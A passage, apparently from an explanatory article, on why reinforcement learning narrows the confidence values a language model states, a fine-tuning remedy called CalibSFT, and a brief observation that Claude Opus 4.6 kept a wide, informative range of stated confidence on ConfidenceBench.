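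If the model states 95% in 99 of 100 attempts at the earlier problem with a 40% chance of success, and 40% in the remaining one, the push towards 40% is 0.01 × (0.16 + 0.139) = 0.003. If it stated the two values equally often, the push would be about 0.076, or 25 times as strong. With the 99-to-1 split, about 85% of groups of 16 sampled responses would contain no response stating 40%, so they would provide no information about that value. The analysis leaves out some features of real training, such as the rescaling of rewards within each group, but it fits the narrow range of values that the researchers observed throughout the run.

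Their remedy, CalibSFT, widens the range of stated confidence before reinforcement learning starts. They sample 50 responses to each question and fine-tune the model to state a confidence halfway between its success rate on that question and the outcome of the particular response (100% if correct, 0% if wrong). For a question the model solves 60% of the time, the target is 80% for a correct response and 30% for a wrong one, which averages 60% over all the responses. They use equal numbers of examples for every target value, and they train the model on the reasoning of correct responses only, so that it doesn't learn to imitate its mistakes. Starting from this model improved calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks and five versions of confidence-based reinforcement learning, with about the same accuracy.

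These experiments used small open models, but a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, also avoided the concentration. On ConfidenceBench its stated confidence covered the whole range, and its more confident answers were more often correct. ffrench-Constant and colleagues measured only its replies, so their results can't show whether a different reward, a better starting point or something else in its training was responsible.
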